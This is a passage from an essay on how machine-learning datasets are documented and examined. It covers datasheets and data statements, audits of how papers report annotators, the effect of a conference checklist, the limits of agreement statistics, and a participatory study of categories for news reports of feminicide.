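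The question of annotators' backgrounds now concerns fewer people, each with more influence. In a large team, averaging reduces the effect of one strict member, but the TikTok study's test set depends on six people, and a scoring guide may depend on one. A client who replaces thousands of annotators with a model therefore has far fewer people to ask about their backgrounds, and more reason to record who wrote the guide and who labelled the test set.

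## Whether engineering methods can examine how datasets are made

Engineers have designed forms that a client can use to record who wrote a scoring guide, without a historian's help. They can also run experiments to test how categories and instructions change labels. If these methods can answer the questions in Denton and colleagues' research programme, machine learning may not need a separate historical and social study of its data.

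### Forms that come with a dataset

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, describing how it behaves and what it is for. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed doing the same for data. Their questions range from why someone made the dataset and who paid for it to how it is maintained. They include who collected the data, such as students, crowdworkers or contractors, and how much those people earned.

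Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all of a datasheet's questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plan in response to an awkward answer. For the same reason, they don't want software to fill in the datasheet. They also say that a datasheet can't prove that a dataset measures what it is supposed to, but may contain enough information to show that the dataset doesn't.

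Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), designed a form specifically for language data. Dataset creators explain on it why they chose the texts, who wrote or spoke them, and who annotated them, including the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. A third version of the form, described in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), has sections on limitations, ethical review and maintenance.

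*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, including Denton, 2022) asks the most detailed questions about annotators, such as "What assumptions do you make about annotators?" and "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" It also asks how annotators' individual answers relate to the published labels, and whether annotators can withdraw their data later.

Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. The team chooses annotators who have experienced online harassment, tells them to expect disagreement, and pays well so that they will take time over difficult tweets. It also picks several tweets that it considers clearly toxic and removes anyone who doesn't mark them as toxic. Anyone who read the form would know that the ratings come from people who have experienced online harassment and who agreed with the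 team on the clear cases.

But the imaginary team took its four-point toxicity scale from earlier research, and the form has no question about who devised the scale or what alternatives they considered. The team also borrowed its definition of toxicity, to be consistent with existing work. Teams can reuse a category in this way from one dataset to the next, filling in every form correctly, without anyone examining the category.

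Datasheets are now a standard recommendation. According to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has adopted the datasheet guidelines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registry.

### What papers report about annotators

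In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019) measured how much researchers disclosed when these forms were new. Five students read each of 164 papers, most of which trained a program to classify tweets, and met weekly with the team leader to settle disagreements. Of the 74 papers for which researchers had collected new labels, 18 gave no information about who the annotators were, 33 didn't say how many there were, and 63 didn't mention training. None of the 11 that used crowdsourcing platforms mentioned pay.

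A follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), covered 200 papers from across the sciences and found 45 that appeared to include new human labels. Only six of these reported that more than one person had labelled the same item. Readers of the other 39 could not tell whether a second annotator would have agreed.

The June 2026 audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is much larger, covering 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at leading language technology venues. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation", then had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro fill in 26 categories for each task. To test the model, 12 academics labelled 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand and agreed on final answers.

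The papers usually gave the source of the annotators (90.4% of tasks), their expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). Information that would help a reader judge the labels was much rarer. The papers seldom released guidelines or mentioned training, and they gave annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks and their political orientation for only 15 tasks in the whole collection. Many tasks had nothing to do with politics, but beliefs are among the best predictors of how people label offensive posts.

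The 90.4% is less informative than it sounds, because a paper counts as naming its source even if it says only that "students" did the work, without saying which students or how the researchers found them. This was also one of the model's weaker categories. Its answer matched the academics' final answer for only 59.4% of test tasks, although it sometimes erred by choosing the wrong source rather than missing one.

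Across all categories, the model matched the academics' final answers 79.9% of the time, while pairs of academics matched each other 79.2% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the academics had discussed their final answers and corrected their slips. The model matched their individual first answers 74.8% of the time. The test left out 20 of the 61 papers originally chosen, because people couldn't agree on how many tasks they contained or found them too complicated, so the model's accuracy on such papers is unknown. The search terms probably favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation, which would make reporting look better than it is.

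### Whether a checklist helped

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was better in the four years from 2022 than in the four years before, according to Kunilovskaya and colleagues:

| Detail reported | 2018–21 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
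| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

But reporting had already been improving before the checklist. To account for this, the researchers scored each task by the share of relevant details reported, fitted a trend to the scores from 2018 to 2021, and compared later scores with a continuation of that trend. They found a modest rise in 2022, no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and slower progress afterwards.

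Progress slowed at about the same time for papers that create datasets and papers that use people to evaluate models. The slowdown is therefore unlikely to be due only to an increase in evaluation papers, which report less than dataset papers.

The checklist may still have been useful. Four years is a short time to project a trend from, and rapid early progress often slows by itself. NeurIPS had introduced a similar checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits before 2022. The main conferences also became more alike after 2022, possibly because of the checklist. It is hard to tell whether the checklist had an effect without a comparable group of conferences that didn't use one.

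Even a perfect record of this kind could include only what the dataset's creators knew. At the petrol station, the annotators and their managers were guessing what the client would value, and a client who never heard about the guessing couldn't put it in a datasheet. Geiger and colleagues warn against treating a checklist as an end in itself. They suggest that researchers observe machine-learning practitioners at work, since papers contain only what their authors chose to report.

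### An assumption that every annotator shares

Even without written records, engineers may be able to find problems in the labels themselves. Statistics on disagreement are good at revealing problems that annotators handle differently, but they miss those that everyone handles the same way.

In the face-labelling project in Sofia, all the annotators had to choose from the same seven "ethnicities", none of which obviously fits a Syrian. Suppose a set of 100 portraits includes 20 Syrians, and the team leader tells two annotators to label anyone from the Middle East "Caucasian". If they both follow this instruction and make no mistakes, their kappa is 1. If a second team labels the same portraits, also without mistakes, from a list that includes "Middle Eastern", its kappa is 1 too, but the two datasets disagree about the 20 Syrians.

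Nothing in the first team's labels reveals this. Dawid and Skene's method would produce error tables showing no mistakes by either annotator. Disaggregated data would contain two identical sets of labels. Gold questions wouldn't help, because their answers come from the same list. Testing a trained model on held-back portraits wouldn't help either, because those portraits were labeled the same way.

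Agreement statistics compare annotators, so they can only detect differences between them. An instruction that is the same for everyone adds nothing to those differences, however much it changes the labels.

However, bad categories often cause disagreement, as the overlapping dictionary definitions of "meet" did for Passonneau and Carpenter. If one annotator in Sofia had called the Syrians "Caucasian" and the other had called them "Indian", kappa would have fallen and somebody might have investigated. Bad categories are most likely to go unnoticed when one person briefs everyone, or when detailed guidelines, which engineers often recommend for good reasons, settle every doubtful case.

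In their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues told the model to count annotators' education as reported whenever a paper described them as experts, because the description implies that someone had checked their qualifications. Under this rule, the share of tasks with education reported more than doubled, from 22.2% in 2018–21 to 47.0% in 2022–25.

If the model followed the rule, it counted most of those tasks automatically. In the later period, 708 of the 894 tasks with education "reported" would be tasks done by experts. Without the expert tasks, the figures fall to 3.0% and 9.8%, although some papers about experts will also have described their education. Running the model again with the same instructions would give much the same answer. The comparison with the academics didn't make the category stand out either, because the model agreed with them on education about as often as on everything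 else. Readers can find the rule only because the researchers published their full instructions.

### Varying the categories

Survey methodologists have a good reply to the argument from shared assumptions. If a list of categories has no visible effect because everyone uses the same one, researchers can give people different lists. Kern and colleagues varied screen layouts in this way. In the invented portrait example, half the annotators could get the list of seven ethnicities and the other half the list of eight. Any difference between the two groups' labels would then show the effect of the missing category.

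Researchers could also add a "none of these" option or a blank box. This might reveal a category they hadn't thought of, if annotators felt free to use the option or the box.

Historians and sociologists can answer that an experiment can only vary things, such as categories, that a researcher has already recognised as choices. The number of possible combinations is less of a problem. Ten design choices with two options each can be combined in 1,024 ways, but statisticians can estimate the separate effect of each choice from as few as 12 versions if the choices don't affect one another much.

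A blank box only partly solves this, because it still implies that annotators can see ethnicity in a face. Ali, who checked the work in Sofia, thought the categories were clear, so he might well have left the box empty. Comparing two lists of ethnicities in an experiment also assumes that a phone company should sort faces by ethnicity at all.

The experiment also cannot show which list is better. If 20 portraits change from "Caucasian" to "Middle Eastern", the client learns that the choice of list affects the labels. Whether to switch lists depends on what the labels are for and what they would mean to the people in the photographs.

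Still, machine-learning researchers can also notice questionable assumptions, as Tsipras and colleagues did with ImageNet's leading question. Historical and social research gives people more chances to notice them, through records of the alternatives that dataset creators rejected and interviews with annotators who found that a category didn't fit. Machine-learning researchers can learn to do this work, but they would then be doing historical and social research rather than replacing it with better statistics.

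### Rewriting categories with the people who use them

Another way to find hidden assumptions is to let annotators help design the task. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reimagining Data Work* with news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They wanted a dataset that marked both harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and good reporting, such as linking a killing to a wider pattern of violence. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, most of them activists, journalists or researchers.

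The researchers based their first list of categories on existing guides for journalists. At an online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, 50 participants split into small groups, labelled one to three articles each, and discussed what the list had missed. They pointed out that photographs can also blame or demean a victim, so the researchers extended the task to images. Participants also proposed a category for grammar, common in Spanish-language coverage, that excuses the killer by leaving him out of the sentence.

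Translation caused a problem that agreement within one language wouldn't have revealed. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional" ("crime of passion"), a phrase that people have long used to excuse such killings.

Some disagreements had no general solution. Participants differed over whether an article should give the exact place of a crime. Existing guides also conflict over naming victims. Some journalists see it as a way to honour them, while newspapers in South Korea usually avoid it to protect families' privacy. Gao and colleagues therefore gave up on a single list for everyone and held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 participants, and English, with 14.

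The Spanish-language workshop went better in this respect. Most participants came from Latin America, and the researchers grouped them by country or region. One group explained that mentioning machete blows can carry a stigma in the Caribbean, and widened the category for articles that present people as outsiders. The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They had useful discussions about terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", but found it harder to turn what they knew about their own countries into a shared list.

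Gao and colleagues aimed for what they call a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose and place. This is more modest than a ground truth, and probably a better description of what many guidelines contain.

The participants also changed the data and questioned the purpose of the project. When they noticed that the collection had few examples of good reporting, they looked for more. They suggested many AI tools, but one participant hoped that the exercise would teach people enough about reporting to make an AI system unnecessary, a view that annotators rarely get to express to a client.

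The study shows that participants can find gaps in a list of categories, but not that the new list produces better labels. The researchers didn't compare labels made with the old and new lists, or report results from a trained model. They could test the new list fairly easily by randomly giving annotators a list with or without the category for grammar that excuses the killer, having both groups label the same articles, and training a model on each set of labels.

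Participants can share blind spots too. The researchers recruited many of them through a network of activists they had worked with for years, and say that shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. A newspaper editor who disagreed with those commitments might have objected to categories that nobody in the workshops questioned. The researchers also still had more power than the participants. They set the pay for the later annotation without consulting them, partly because budgets and payment systems left little to negotiate.

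The process was also slow. After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles at home, averaging 15.5 each, or about 430 sets of labels in total. They each received $40, plus between $50 and $150 if they labelled more articles, which works out at $3 to $12 per article. When they wrote the paper, Gao and colleagues were still considering whether they had the capacity to run a separate Portuguese workshop.

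These figures rule out labelling millions of items this way, but a group can agree on categories in a few workshops, and other annotators or a model can then apply them to as many articles as the client likes. The cost depends mainly on how many places need their own list of categories. A dataset of Latin American news may need only a few lists. A company whose chatbot answers questions in nearly every country would need a great many, or would have to choose which places' categories to use everywhere else.
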